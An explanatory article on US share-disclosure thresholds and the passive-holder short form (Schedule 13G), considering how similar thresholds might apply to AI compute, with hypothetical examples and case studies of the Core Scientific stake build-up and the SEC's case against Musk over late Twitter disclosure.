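# Disclosure Thresholds for Large Holdings of AI Compute and AI Company Shares, and the Treatment of Holders Who Declare Themselves Passive

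## What is a disclosure threshold, and what is a passive holder?

A disclosure threshold is the size of holding above which a holder must report who they are, how much they hold and, often, why they hold it. The best-developed rules of this kind concern company shares. In the United States, a person who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must file a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. A passive holder is one who declares that they do not aim to control the company or influence who controls it, and US law lets such a holder file a shorter report.

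Large holdings in artificial intelligence are broadly of two kinds. One is shares in the companies that build AI models or own the machines behind them, and ordinary share law applies to these unchanged. The other is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Some rules on compute have size thresholds, and some depend on a declared use, meaning what a holder or customer says the chips are for. No known rule gives a lighter duty to a compute holder that declares itself passive, so the passive category, which is settled law for shares, is only an analogy when applied to compute.

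### The four parts of a threshold

Whoever writes a disclosure threshold must decide what counts towards the holding, how large the holding must be, how soon the report is due, and who can read it. A bad decision on one of these can make the others much less effective. For example, a low threshold achieves little if the report arrives a year late.

Disclosure thresholds for US shares apply to beneficial ownership, which means the power to vote or sell shares, or a right to acquire them within 60 days, whoever the registered owner is. In staff answers last updated in November 2026, the SEC (2017) explains that a shareholder who hands every voting and selling decision to an adviser remains a beneficial owner if the contract lets them take those powers back within 60 days. The holding is measured as a percentage of outstanding shares. Shares that a company has bought back no longer count as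 outstanding, so a buyback can push a holder past 5% even if the holder buys nothing.

The 5% trigger is a fraction, which makes sense for shares because the weight of a block of votes depends on how many other votes there are. An absolute amount is a more natural trigger for compute, because a computing cluster (machines linked by fast networking so they can work on one task) can train the same model however many chips other people own.

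The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) cut the deadline for the long report from the ten days Congress set in 1968 to five business days. Until the report is public, the holder can keep buying at a price that does not yet reflect their plans.

Share reports are public because Congress wanted to alert companies and the market to rapid share-buying by people who might change control of a company. Reports about compute don't have to be public. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists leaks of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the risks of regulating AI through chips, which is one reason to send compute reports only to a government office.

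### Why passive holders report less

Until 1998, US rules required most buyers of more than 5% of a company's shares, other than institutions, to file a long form (Schedule 13D), whatever their reasons for buying. Institutions such as banks, insurers and registered investment advisers could file a short form (Schedule 13G) if they bought in the ordinary course of business and without seeking control of the company. The long form, unlike the short one, requires a holder to give the source and amount of the money, the purpose of the purchase, any plans for the company, trades over the previous sixty days, and any contracts involving the shares, with copies of the written ones. The SEC's *Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (1996) argued that the long form could put an unnecessary burden on people whose purchases had nothing to do with control, and proposed letting them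 use the short form.

Reducing paperwork was part of the case for the short form, though a modest part on the SEC's own figures. In the final rule, *Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (1998), the SEC estimated that a long form took 14.75 hours to complete and a short one 10 hours. It expected 1,857 filers a year to switch to the short form, saving roughly 8,800 hours across the whole market. That figure excludes any harm to investors from revealing their financing and contracts to competitors.

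The better argument for the new rule was the number of harmless filings. SEC economists looked at 110 long forms from late 1994 and found that 76% disclosed no control purpose. In a second sample of 100 forms from 1997, 63% stated a passive purpose, and 53% both stated one and reported less than 20% of the shares, so the new rule would cover them. Anyone watching for takeovers therefore had to read two or three irrelevant reports for each relevant one. The SEC expected that with fewer long forms, both its staff and the market would spot control bids sooner. The samples are small and record what filers said about themselves, but those filers were already giving full disclosure, so they had less to gain by calling themselves passive than a filer has today. In 2022 the SEC received 8,433 initial short forms and 1,161 initial long ones, though more than half of the short forms came from institutions,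 which could already use that form under separate rules before 1998.

Lawmakers also have reason not to deter investment. A buyer who must announce a stake early may pay more for the rest of it, and so may decide not to invest. The SEC conceded in 2023 that a shorter deadline could reduce the expected profits of activists, investors who buy a stake to press for changes at a company, and so weaken some of their incentive. It also judged that most campaigns would go ahead unaffected. This concern applies only weakly, at best, to passive holders, since the market presumably reacts less to news that a fund with no such plans has bought 6%.

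In return for these gains, the regulator relies on the holder's own statement of its purpose. The SEC acknowledged in 1998 that a control purpose "reflects the state of mind of a filing person" and that filers have incentives to disclose less. Outsiders can check the number of shares against records, but they have no such record of a holder's purpose, which can change overnight without any trade. Passive holders also don't have to disclose the details of funding, contracts and recent trades that would help the public judge whether the stated purpose is true. For these reasons, the SEC added safeguards, including a 20% ceiling and a temporary bar on voting and buying once the purpose changes.

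The law offers the short form to holders with no control purpose, so using it is not evidence of concealment. A passive holder may still choose the long form, and the SEC thought the market could learn something about the holder's intentions from that choice.

### Three ways to hold AI capacity

A person can hold AI capacity by owning shares in a company that owns chips, by owning the chips themselves, or by having a contract to use someone else's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rely mostly on contracts. They own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. They rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle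 together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A company can also both supply and rent capacity. Google, which owns a very large fleet of chips and rents capacity to others, also rents some from SpaceX.

Suppose a listed company called Northmere owns 40,000 AI chips in one data centre. It does no AI work itself and has leased all the chips for three years to a developer called Ostrin. An investment fund, Calder, holds 9% of Northmere's shares. Under a share-disclosure rule, Calder must report its stake, but the report does not mention Ostrin. A register of chip owners would list Northmere. If cloud companies had to report their large customers, their reports would name Ostrin but not Calder. Even if all these records were accurate, a regulator with only one of them would misjudge who has what. Ostrin could also double its capacity by signing a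 second lease with another owner, and neither Northmere's share register nor the register of chips would change.

Only the share rule in this example is current law. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues explored a chip registry and compulsory reports from cloud providers, among other options, but did not prescribe either.

Real contracts are more complicated than Ostrin's lease, so "use" needs a definition as much as "ownership" does. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that the developer may lack operational control of the chips running those models and so be unable to move them to research. Whether those chips are counted as the developer's may change the estimates by around 10 to 25%.

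### Measuring computing power

Chips differ greatly in speed, so a count of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. The basic unit is the operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations per second measure how fast a machine can work, and total operations measure how much work it has done. Researchers use the total to describe the size of a training run.

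Speed depends on how long the numbers are. A chip represents each number with a fixed count of binary digits, or bits, and generally gets through short numbers faster than long ones. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the company Nvidia, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export controls, corrects for length by multiplying the speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits:

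1,979 × 8 = 15,832

A chip that did half as many operations per second on numbers twice as long would have the same TPP.

If Northmere's 40,000 chips are all H100s, their combined rated speed is about 7.9 × 10^19 operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they could perform at most about 6.8 × 10^24 operations in a day. In practice they would perform fewer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

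The choice of unit can change which holders look large. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100 equivalents by comparing speeds on 8-bit numbers, and it uses the 16-bit speed for chips that cannot handle 8-bit numbers. A chip of that sort that performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second counts as half an H100, but its TPP is 15,840, practically the same as an H100's. A holder of such chips would therefore look twice as large when measured by TPP as when measured in H100 equivalents.

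### Intention, capacity and conduct

A rule can test what a holder intends to do, what the holding enables them to do, or what they have done. US share law uses all three tests at different points.

The 5% trigger applies regardless of intention. In one case in the SEC staff answers, a customer told a broker to buy up to 4.9% of a company, but the broker bought more than 5% by mistake. The customer must still report, despite refusing to pay for the excess and ordering its sale.

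In the passive certification, the signed statement on the short form, the holder must certify that the shares have neither the purpose nor the effect of changing or influencing control, so intention is only part of the test. SEC rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, which a person can have without using it. SEC staff therefore think a director who owns more than 5% will most likely be unable to certify, because a board seat brings influence over the company even if the director does not seek control.

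A holder's conduct matters because it shows purpose and has effects. A fund that tells managers what it thinks of their pay, and how its views may inform its vote, generally keeps its passive status. It may lose that status if it threatens to oppose the company's board candidates unless the pay policy changes. Other laws use different tests. For example, a holder whose dealings with management disqualify it from the "solely for the purpose of investment" exemption in US merger law does not lose the short form for that reason alone.

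For compute, intention corresponds to the declared use, capacity to the power of the cluster, and conduct to the work the chips have done. Capacity is by far the easiest of these to establish. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute suits regulation partly because large clusters are detectable and their power is easy to measure, report and verify. Conduct is harder to see with compute than with shares. A shareholder who turns active usually has to approach managers or other shareholders, but the user of a cluster can switch from one computing job to another, and perhaps only the cloud provider could notice.

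It is also unclear who the passive holder of compute would be. Northmere is the nearest candidate, since it owns the chips and lets its tenant choose what to run on them. But control of compute means the power to decide who runs what on it, and Northmere keeps a good part of that power because it chose Ostrin as its tenant and can choose another in three years. Calder, with 9% of the shares and no board seat, has no comparable power. A lawmaker who wanted a passive tier for compute would have to decide whether a landlord like Northmere belongs in it, since the share rules do not settle this.

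## What must a shareholder declare to be treated as passive?

In the United States, a shareholder who wants to count as passive must sign the passive certification on Schedule 13G, the short form. One class of holder may file the same form without certifying anything, so a large AI investor's use of the form does not prove that the investor is passive. A reader must also check which of three filing routes the investor used.

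These rules are in force as of December 2026 and make no exception for AI companies. They apply to voting shares registered with the SEC, including those listed on a US exchange. A stake in a private AI developer usually triggers no report, however large it is.

### The three routes to Schedule 13G

Schedule 13D, the long form, is the default above 5%. SEC Rule 13d-1 offers three ways to file the short form instead.

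Qualified institutions use Rule 13d-1(b). The SEC's list includes brokers, banks, insurers, registered funds, registered investment advisers, pension plans, and foreign institutions whose home regulation is substantially comparable. They must have bought the shares in the ordinary course of business. The holder itself must be a listed type of institution. In one SEC staff answer, an investment partnership cannot use the rule because it is not a listed type, even though its sole general partner is a broker.

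Passive investors use Rule 13d-1(c), which is open to anyone who owns less than 20% and can make the certification. The partnership, a technology company or a rich individual could use it. The SEC reserves the term "passive investor" for holders who use this rule, although qualified institutions also certify that they do not seek control.

Exempt investors file under Rule 13d-1(d). They own more than 5% but have not made an acquisition that triggers Schedule 13D, often because they bought their shares before the company registered them.

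| | Schedule 13D | Qualified institution, 13d-1(b) | Passive investor, 13d-1(c) | Exempt investor, 13d-1(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any holder above 5% | Listed types of institution that bought in the ordinary course of business, with no control purpose or effect | Any holder with no control purpose or effect | Holders above 5% who made no acquisition that triggers Schedule 13D |
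| Certification | None; the holder states its purpose and plans | Ordinary course of business; no control purpose or effect | No control purpose or effect | None |
| First report | Five business days after passing 5% | 45 days after the end of the quarter in which it passes 5%; if it passes 10% sooner, five business days after the end of that month | Five business days after passing 5% | 45 days after the end of the quarter in which the duty arises |
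| Amendments | Two business days after a material change | 45 days after the end of a quarter with a material change; also five business days after the end of a month in which it passes 10%, or later moves by more than 5% of the class | 45 days after the end of a quarter with a material change; also two business days after passing 10%, or later moving by more than 5% of the class | 45 days after the end of a quarter with a material change |
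| Ceiling | None | None | Below 20% | None |

The SEC's 2023 amendments set the deadlines for first reports. The deadlines for reporting later changes are in *Filing of amendments to Schedules 13D or 13G*, on eCFR, the federal government's online copy of the rule. On the long form, buying or selling 1% of the class always counts as a material change. Short-form filers do not have to report a change in their percentage caused only by a change in the company's total number of shares.

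The reporting deadline depends heavily on the route chosen. Suppose that Calder, the fund from the earlier example, passed 5% of Northmere on Friday 2 January 2026 and held 9% at the end of March. As a passive investor, it would have to report by 9 January. As a qualified institution, it would have until 15 May, and it would have nothing to report if its holding had fallen to 5% or less by 31 March. If it had gone above 10% in January and stayed there to the end of the month, the institutional deadline would be 6 February.

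In 1998 the SEC justified giving institutions more time to disclose by saying that they trade routinely and are less likely to abuse the process. Some commenters argued that anyone able to make the certification should get the same treatment. The SEC disagreed because it wanted investors to learn sooner about blocks of votes that might affect control. That reasoning depends on trusting institutions more than other holders, since a pension fund with 9% of a company has as many votes as a private partnership with 9%, yet investors may learn about the pension fund's stake four months later.

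Financial groups must normally add together the shares their subsidiaries hold. The SEC accepts separate totals where the units vote and invest independently, and it expects the groups to keep written policies that prevent information from passing between the units and to get an independent assessment every year. Two independent units with 4% each could therefore hold 8% of an AI company together without either having to report.

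### Purpose and effect

On the form, the holder certifies that they did not acquire and do not hold the shares "for the purpose of or with the effect of changing or influencing" control of the company. They also certify that the shares are not connected with any transaction that has that purpose or effect. Someone who buys shares to help another person's takeover bid therefore cannot sign, even if they do not want control themselves.

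The words "acquired" and "held" mean that the holder has to be passive when buying and remain so afterwards. Because the test also covers "influencing", a holder who wants a say in who runs the company fails it, even with no wish to take the company over.

"Purpose" refers to what the holder wants, and a holder can fail this part without a settled plan. The SEC wrote in 1998 that holders who cannot certify because they might seek to influence control must use the long form. A cloud company that buys 7% of a listed AI developer and thinks it may bid for the rest if the price falls should therefore not certify, even if it has taken no step towards a bid.

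"Effect" refers to what the holding, or the holder's conduct, brings about. The SEC's guidance gives the example of a shareholder proposal to abolish a staggered board, where shareholders elect only some of the directors each year. A challenger generally needs more than one annual meeting to win a majority on such a board. A fund might oppose staggered boards at all companies as a matter of good governance. But if an outsider is already trying to take control of a particular company, abolishing its staggered board could help the outsider succeed, and the fund's proposal could have a disqualifying effect that the fund never wanted.

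Directors usually cannot declare that their holding does not have the effect of influencing control, because a board seat gives them influence. SEC staff treat officers the same way. The staff say "most likely", which allows for exceptions, but they don't describe any. A founder who still sits on the board of an AI company would therefore usually have to file Schedule 13D or, if they acquired the shares before the company registered them, use the exempt route.

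The size of a holding does not by itself determine whether the holder is passive. The SEC said it did not intend to presume that a shareholder has control at 20% or is passive below it, though it thought a holder approaching 20% would rarely be able to certify that it was passive. One commenter had wanted a ceiling of 10%. The SEC set no ceiling for qualified institutions because it thought one might burden firms that buy shares in the ordinary course of business.

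A passive holder also does not have to stay silent or side with management. In the SEC's view, voting for a challenger's candidates in a contested board election does not by itself disqualify a shareholder from using the short form.

### Why an exempt investor certifies nothing

US law requires the long form when someone acquires registered shares. A person who bought all their shares while the company was private has not acquired registered shares, so once the company registers them, that person must report the holding but does not have to explain it. The exempt route therefore depends on when the holder bought, not on whether the holder is passive. In one SEC staff answer, a group that had held its shares in a private company with the purpose or effect of influencing control reported on Schedule 13G after the company registered the shares.

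This matters for AI companies that list after years of private funding. Suppose Ostrin, the developer that leases Northmere's chips, registers its shares on 10 February 2026. A cloud company that invested years earlier owns 22% and openly wants a say in Ostrin's strategy. It has until 15 May to report, makes no certification, and is not subject to the 20% ceiling. It reports on the same form as an index fund. The form records which route the filer took, but a database that lists only "13G" will group the cloud company with the index fund.

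An exempt investor can buy more shares and stay exempt, but SEC staff explain that it loses the exemption if its acquisitions over the previous twelve months total more than 2% of the class. If it buys within a year of registration, that period includes time when the company was private. Suppose the cloud company bought 1.5% of Ostrin in October 2025 and buys another 1% of the same class in June 2026. The total is 2.5%, so it must then report its whole holding on Schedule 13D, because it is not passive and holds at least 20%. A group can lose the exemption without buying anything if it admits a new member who owns more than 2%.

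Holders who go above 5% without taking any action to acquire shares can also use the exempt route. This can happen when the company buys back shares from others, or when a parent company spins off a subsidiary and distributes its shares. SEC staff deny the exemption to anyone who influenced the decision, including directors and officers. Otherwise a controlling shareholder could arrange a buyback and then claim that the increase in its stake was involuntary.

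### When the intention changes or the holding reaches 20%

A qualified institution or passive investor that begins to hold its shares with the purpose or effect of changing or influencing control of the company must file Schedule 13D within five business days. From that change until ten calendar days after filing, the holder may not vote the shares, direct how others vote them, or buy more shares in the company or in any person that controls it. The SEC calls this a cooling-off period and meant it to give the market time to react before the holder votes or buys again. The SEC did not rewrite the paragraphs that impose these restrictions when it shortened the filing deadline in 2023.

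Suppose Calder decides on Monday 2 March 2026 to try to replace Northmere's board. It must file by 9 March. If it files that day, the bar lasts until the end of 19 March. If it files on 3 March, the bar ends on 13 March. Without a filing, the bar continues indefinitely. This gives an honest holder good reason to file early. But the bar starts on the day Calder changes its mind, a date outsiders usually cannot observe, and Calder can keep every share it bought before that day.

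Seven commenters discussed this part of the 1998 proposal, and four wanted a shorter bar. The SEC kept it at ten days, partly because it had just agreed to let passive investors update their reports less often than it had first proposed.

A passive investor who reaches 20% faces the same filing duty and bar, even if their intention has not changed. This trigger is much easier to enforce because it depends on the number of shares held rather than on a state of mind. In a chart published with the 1998 rule, the 20% bar applies only to passive investors, while the bar after a change of intention also covers qualified institutions (SEC, 1998). Exempt investors face neither bar because they never certified an intention that could change.

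An institution that stops buying in the ordinary course of business, or loses its institutional status, can avoid the long form if it still has no control purpose or effect and owns less than 20%. To do so, it switches to the passive-investor route within five business days.

A holder who started on the short form may return to it once they can certify again, or once a passive investor's holding drops below 20%. The SEC reasoned that Schedule 13D would be a clearer signal if holders who no longer sought control could stop filing it. According to SEC staff, a holder who was never eligible for the short form must first fall to 5% or below and file a final Schedule 13D amendment, and may then qualify if their holding rises above 5% again.

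### Where talking becomes influencing

Most large shareholders talk to the companies they own, so the practical question is how much they can say and still certify. The SEC's 1998 guidance dealt mainly with proposals that shareholders put to a vote and campaigns in support of them, and it sorted these largely by subject:

- Proposals on social issues, such as environmental policy, would mostly be safe, and proposals on executive pay normally would be.
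- Removing a staggered board or a poison pill (a device that makes a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive) might or might not be disqualifying, depending on the circumstances.
- Campaigns to sell the company, restructure it or replace its directors in a contested election would mostly be disqualifying.

The SEC also looked at how the shareholder behaved. A fund that applied one governance policy to every company it held shares in had a better claim to be passive than one that singled out a takeover target. Submitting a proposal was less suspicious than campaigning for it independently.

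In February 2025, SEC staff gave much more weight to whether a holder pressures the company. They kept the rule that a demand to sell or restructure the company disqualifies a holder from passive status, whatever the tone. On other subjects, a holder may explain its views but not apply pressure. The staff's examples of these subjects include executive pay, poison pills, staggered boards, and social, environmental and political policy. A threat to vote against the company's board candidates can count as pressure whether the holder makes it "explicitly or implicitly".

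A fund that wants Northmere to publish the names of the developers that rent its chips can say so in a meeting and explain that the issue may affect its votes. If it makes the same request but adds that it will oppose the chair's re-election unless Northmere publishes the names by June, it may have to file Schedule 13D.

After the 2025 answer, a fund manager who had treated pay as a safe subject could in practice no longer rely on the subject alone to be treated as passive. The answer does not strictly contradict the 1998 guidance, because a public proposal on pay and a private threat over pay are different acts.

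A mistake has serious consequences for an index manager, a firm whose funds hold every company in a market index. Such a manager often owns more than 5% of a company and cannot sell its shares when it dislikes the management, so it exerts influence mainly by voting and talking to the company. If it stops qualifying as passive shortly before an annual meeting, the cooling-off period could prevent it from casting the votes it had threatened to use. The ban on buying would also be awkward, because an index fund has to buy more shares when savers put in money.

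The February answers confused investors, who cut back their contact with companies at least temporarily, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *New Schedule 13D and 13G CFIs Aim to Clarify the Impact of Communications Between Issuers and Investors* (2026). Investors and companies then adjusted, for example by circulating agendas before meetings and adding disclaimers about the purpose of the conversation. The agendas at least record what the parties meant to discuss, but the disclaimers prove little because a fund manager can still make a threat after reading one out.

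Weil, another law firm, says the February answers had an "immediate chilling effect" on communication between companies and their large institutional shareholders, and welcomed the clarification that followed. That clarification came in three new answers, which the SEC's *Corporation Finance Interpretations Update* (2026) dates to 2 September. They concern ordinary contacts that cautious lawyers had reason to worry about:

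- **Meetings the company requests.** SEC staff think a shareholder is less likely to be seeking influence when the company asks for the meeting, or wants to know why the shareholder voted as they did. Taking part does not by itself cost the shareholder the short form.
- **Talks with people who are soliciting votes.** A shareholder may tell someone who is collecting votes, such as a dissident investor, what they think and how that could affect their vote.
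- **Requests for clarification.** A shareholder may ask a company to explain facts or statements in its filings.

The 2025 position on pressure still applies. The first two answers cover a conversation only "by itself", and the third covers a shareholder who contacts the company "solely" to understand what it has published. If Northmere invites a fund to a meeting and the fund uses the meeting to threaten the chair, the fund would probably lose its passive status despite the invitation.

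The staff have a good textual case, because holders certify that they are not "influencing" control, and a credible threat to vote out directors is an obvious way to influence the people who run a company. A test based on subject alone would let a holder with 9% dictate policy on any topic on the safe list, while other shareholders saw only a short form. Under the staff's approach, the holder can still apply pressure but must disclose its purpose and plans.

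The main objection is that the line penalises funds for being candid with companies. A fund may vote against a director without warning and remain passive, yet it risks that status if it first tells the company what would change its vote. Many companies would presumably prefer the warning. The word "implicitly" makes this worse, because a listener could infer a threat when a fund merely mentions its published voting policy and points out that the company falls short of it. The staff's own example depends on whether the fund says such things to apply pressure, which is hard to establish from a private conversation.

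On balance, a shareholder's conduct is a better test of passivity than the subject it discusses, but this version of the test is too vague for a rule with such severe consequences. The answers are also staff interpretations, not rules the Commission has adopted, and the staff say that each case depends on all its facts.

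## How can a passive declaration delay or hide a growing stake?

A passive declaration can postpone the first report of a stake, and it lets the holder leave out plans, contracts and recent trades. It does not change which shares count. Holders can also build stakes out of public view by methods that don't depend on a declaration.

A holder can delay or hide a growing stake in five main ways. It can keep buying after passing 5% until the report is due, or file the short form while it is still forming its plans for the company. A contract can cap the number of shares the holder may convert. A swap can give it the profits on shares without the votes. Several holders can also act together without reporting as a group.

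Buying before the deadline and relying on a binding cap are both lawful. Swaps are lawful unless they are part of a scheme to evade reporting. Filing the short form is lawful if the certification is true and the holder switches forms when it stops being true. Acting as an unreported group is unlawful once the members' combined shares pass 5%.

### Buying before the report is due

A holder who passes 5% has five business days to file Schedule 13D, or Schedule 13G as a passive investor, and may keep buying in the meantime. SEC staff start the count on the day after the trade, even if the trade settles later. The report must be accurate on the day of filing, so it includes any shares the holder bought during the wait. By then, other investors have sold without knowing about the buyer.

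A build-up in Core Scientific, a US data-centre company, shows how this works. Situational Awareness LP is a San Francisco investment adviser run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fund it manages passed 5% of Core Scientific on Tuesday 12 August 2025, and the adviser filed the long form on 19 August, the last day allowed. Situational Awareness LP's *Schedule 13D* (2025) lists every purchase in the previous 60 days, so a reader can work backwards from the final total of 17,682,918 shares. The fund bought 615,413 shares on 13 August and 3,064,787 on 12 August:

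17,682,918 − 615,413 = 17,067,505 shares after trading on 12 August

17,067,505 − 3,064,787 = 14,002,718 shares before trading on 12 August

The company had 305,408,442 shares outstanding, so one day's buying took the stake from 4.6% to 5.6%.

| Date | Shares held | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first listed purchase, 18 July 2025 | 7,432,625 | 2.4% |
| Before trading on 12 August | 14,002,718 | 4.6% |
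| After trading on 12 August | 17,067,505 | 5.6% |
| At filing, 19 August | 17,682,918 | 5.8% |
| 9 October | 28,756,478 | 9.4% |

The fund bought on only one of the five days, spending about $8.5 million on another 0.2% of the company. It had nearly doubled its stake in the four weeks before 12 August, while it had no duty to report on either form. The market would therefore have learned very little more from an instant report at 5%. In this case, the threshold hid far more of the buying than the deadline did.

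The fund kept buying after it filed. Situational Awareness LP's *Schedule 13D/A* (2025), an amendment filed on 14 October, reported a stake of 9.4% of 307,355,193 shares and total spending of $362 million, up from $213 million in August. The amendment was also on time, because long-form filers have two business days to report a material change and 13 October was a federal holiday. Core Scientific's shareholders were due to vote later that month on a merger with CoreWeave, the cloud provider. The fund did not necessarily have 9.4% of the votes at that meeting, because a company fixes its list of voters on an earlier record date, and someone who sells after that date can keep the vote.

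Suppose a registered investment adviser had passed 5% in August, stayed below 10% and been able to certify as a qualified institution. By declaring itself passive, it could lawfully have waited until 14 November 2025 to file its first report. Shareholders would have voted on the merger before learning from that report that a single investor had more than 9% of the company. Situational Awareness used the long form, so the market knew about the stake roughly two months before the vote.

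### SEC v. Musk

The leading case on delay concerns Elon Musk's purchases of Twitter shares in 2022. The account below comes from the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2026), and no court has tried its allegations.

In January 2022 Musk's wealth manager told a broker to buy large blocks of Twitter shares through the Elon Musk Revocable Trust, of which Musk is the sole trustee. The manager told the broker to keep the stake below 5% and avoid pushing up the price. In late February the broker repeatedly suggested getting legal advice about disclosure. Neither Musk nor the manager got any in February or March, and on 8 March the manager told the broker to go past 5%.

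The trust passed 5% on Monday 14 March. The law then allowed ten calendar days, so Musk and the trust had to file by 24 March, whichever form they used. By the close of trading on 24 March they owned more than 7%. The SEC's claim is not based on purchases made before the deadline, because those were lawful. Under the present five-business-day rule, the report would have been due on 21 March.

Musk and the trust did not file the report due on 24 March. The trust bought shares on five more days between 25 March and 1 April, spending just over $500 million and taking the stake above 9%. On 4 April, eleven days late, Musk and the trust disclosed the holding on Schedule 13G. Twitter's share price rose 27% that day, to $49.97. On 5 April they filed Schedule 13D, disclosing that Musk had accepted a seat on the board.

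The SEC originally put the saving from the late report at $150 million. The purchases listed in the complaint make it possible to check that figure roughly:

| Date in 2022 | Shares bought (millions, approximate) | Average price | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 3.5 | $38.20 | $134 |
| 28 March | 2.6 | $38.77 | $101 |
| 29 March | 2.9 | $40.30 | $117 |
| 31 March | 2.0 | $38.82 | $78 |
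| 1 April | 2.2 | $39.34 | $87 |

That makes about 13.2 million shares for $516 million. At the closing price on 4 April, they would have cost about $660 million, or $144 million more. This comparison assumes that a report on 24 March would have raised the price just as much and that Musk would still have bought the same number of shares. He might well have bought fewer and so saved less, but the shareholders who sold to him would still have missed the higher price.

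The SEC sued Musk in January 2025, and in February 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case. Three months later the agency agreed to settle. The SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026) sets out the terms. The SEC added the trust as a defendant on the day it proposed the settlement. The trust would pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and accept a permanent order not to break the reporting rules, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC would then drop the case against Musk personally.

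Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement on 8 July 2026 with open reluctance, according to *Elon Musk's judge has 'significant misgivings' about $1.5 million Twitter settlement* (Gerut, 2026). The SEC admitted that it had never before settled this kind of violation with a trust while leaving out the trustee and beneficiary. The judge thought this trust "a particularly odd candidate" for the first such settlement, since Musk is both its trustee and its beneficiary. She also noted that the SEC had dropped its demand for the $150 million, which could have gone to the shareholders who sold. The penalty goes to the government instead.

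The SEC replied that it had not recovered such gains in similar cases, and that $1.5 million was its largest penalty for this type of violation. The judge thought the comparison was incomplete, because earlier violations had not helped anyone take over a company and save $150 million. But she believed that she had limited power to reject a settlement, and that voters would have to decide whether the government had done enough.

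### Certifying while plans are forming

In the Twitter case, Musk filed nothing until 4 April, so the passive certification did not cause the delay. His choice of form that day raises a separate problem.

When Musk and the trust filed as passive investors on the morning of 4 April, he had been discussing Twitter's future with its leaders for a week, the SEC alleges. On 27 March he asked a director about taking the company private. On 31 March he told the chief executive and the chair that buying Twitter was one of the options he was considering. On 3 April he orally accepted a seat on the board.

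If these allegations are right, the certification is hard to defend. A director can rarely make that certification, and the SEC has held since 1998 that anyone who might seek control must use the long form. Yet the SEC claimed only that the report was late. The reporting duty carries strict liability, so the SEC did not have to prove intent, only how many shares the trust owned and when. A claim about the certification would have required evidence of purpose or effect, which may be why the SEC did not bring one. In any case, the public relied on the short form for only a day.

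Most holders who change their minds about staying passive do nothing wrong. Suppose Calder buys 7% of Northmere as an ordinary investment, files the short form, and decides a year later to seek seats on the board. The first filing was true when Calder signed it, and Calder breaks the law only if it switches forms late or ignores the cooling-off period.

Plans form gradually, which can make it difficult to tell when a holder must disclose them. SEC staff discuss an investor with 6% whose long form says it has no current plans but reserves the right to make some. The investor later decides to take the company private and hires an investment bank, which draws up terms, but nobody has yet approached the company. The staff say the investor must already amend its report, because a general reservation of rights is no longer enough once a holder has "formulated a specific intention".

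That answer applies to holders already on Schedule 13D. A short-form filer must act sooner, because it can lose eligibility for that form before it has any specific plan. But the early stages of a plan leave few traces. A manager who has begun to consider a bid may have written nothing down, and there may be no dated document such as an investment bank's engagement letter.

A holder that moves to the long form does not always reveal much about its purpose. In August 2025 Situational Awareness LP stated that it had bought Core Scientific shares because it thought they were undervalued. It said it had no present plan for the company but might recommend action to management or shareholders, including mergers, asset sales or changes in control. The fund repeated this wording in its October amendment, when its stake had reached 9.4% and a merger vote was approaching. Such wording is lawful for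 a holder with no specific intention, and nothing in either filing suggests that the fund had one. Readers did learn what the fund had paid, when it had bought and who controlled it, which the short form would not have shown.

### Ownership caps

A warrant is a right to buy new shares from the company at a fixed price, and a convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Shares that a holder can acquire within 60 days count towards the 5% threshold, so someone with many warrants or notes may have to report before converting any of them. An ownership cap can prevent this. It is a contract term that stops the holder from converting warrants or notes if their stake would rise above a set percentage, which removes their right to acquire the excess shares.

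The SEC staff's test is whether the cap is binding and valid. They give examples of terms that help: the holder cannot waive the cap, a court would enforce it, it appears in the company's governing instruments, and it also applies to the holder's affiliates and to anyone who acquires the securities from them. Suppose Calder owns 3% of Northmere and has notes that it could convert into another 7%, with its total stake capped at 4.99%. If the cap is binding, Calder has nothing to report. If Calder can waive the cap at any time, it already has the right to acquire the shares, so it must report a stake of more than 9%.

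A binding cap limits how many shares a holder has at one time, but not how many it acquires in total. Calder could convert up to the cap, sell the shares and convert again, without ever owning 5%. This would be a poor way to gain control, because Calder would lose the votes each time it sold.

Timing and conditions can have the same effect as a cap. Staff do not count shares if the right to acquire them depends on an event outside the holder's control, such as the SEC declaring a registration statement effective. They also do not count warrants that the holder cannot exercise for another six months. A long-form filer must still describe such warrants and attach the contract, but the short form has no equivalent requirement. A passive holder can therefore have a future right to a much larger stake without mentioning it on the form.

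A cap limited the same fund's stake in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing, but documents for the company's annual meeting disclosed how large the stake could become. In June 2026 the fund received pre-funded warrants in a private placement, a sale of securities directly to selected investors. The buyer of a pre-funded warrant pays almost the whole price at the start and a nominal amount when exchanging it for a share. Boardroom Alpha's *Sharonai Holdings Inc* (2026), a summary of the meeting documents, reports that the warrants covered 6,374,823 shares. The fund could not use them to go above 19.99% of the company unless shareholders approved. Nasdaq's listing rules required a vote because full exercise would give the fund about 21.3%, the largest position of any holder.

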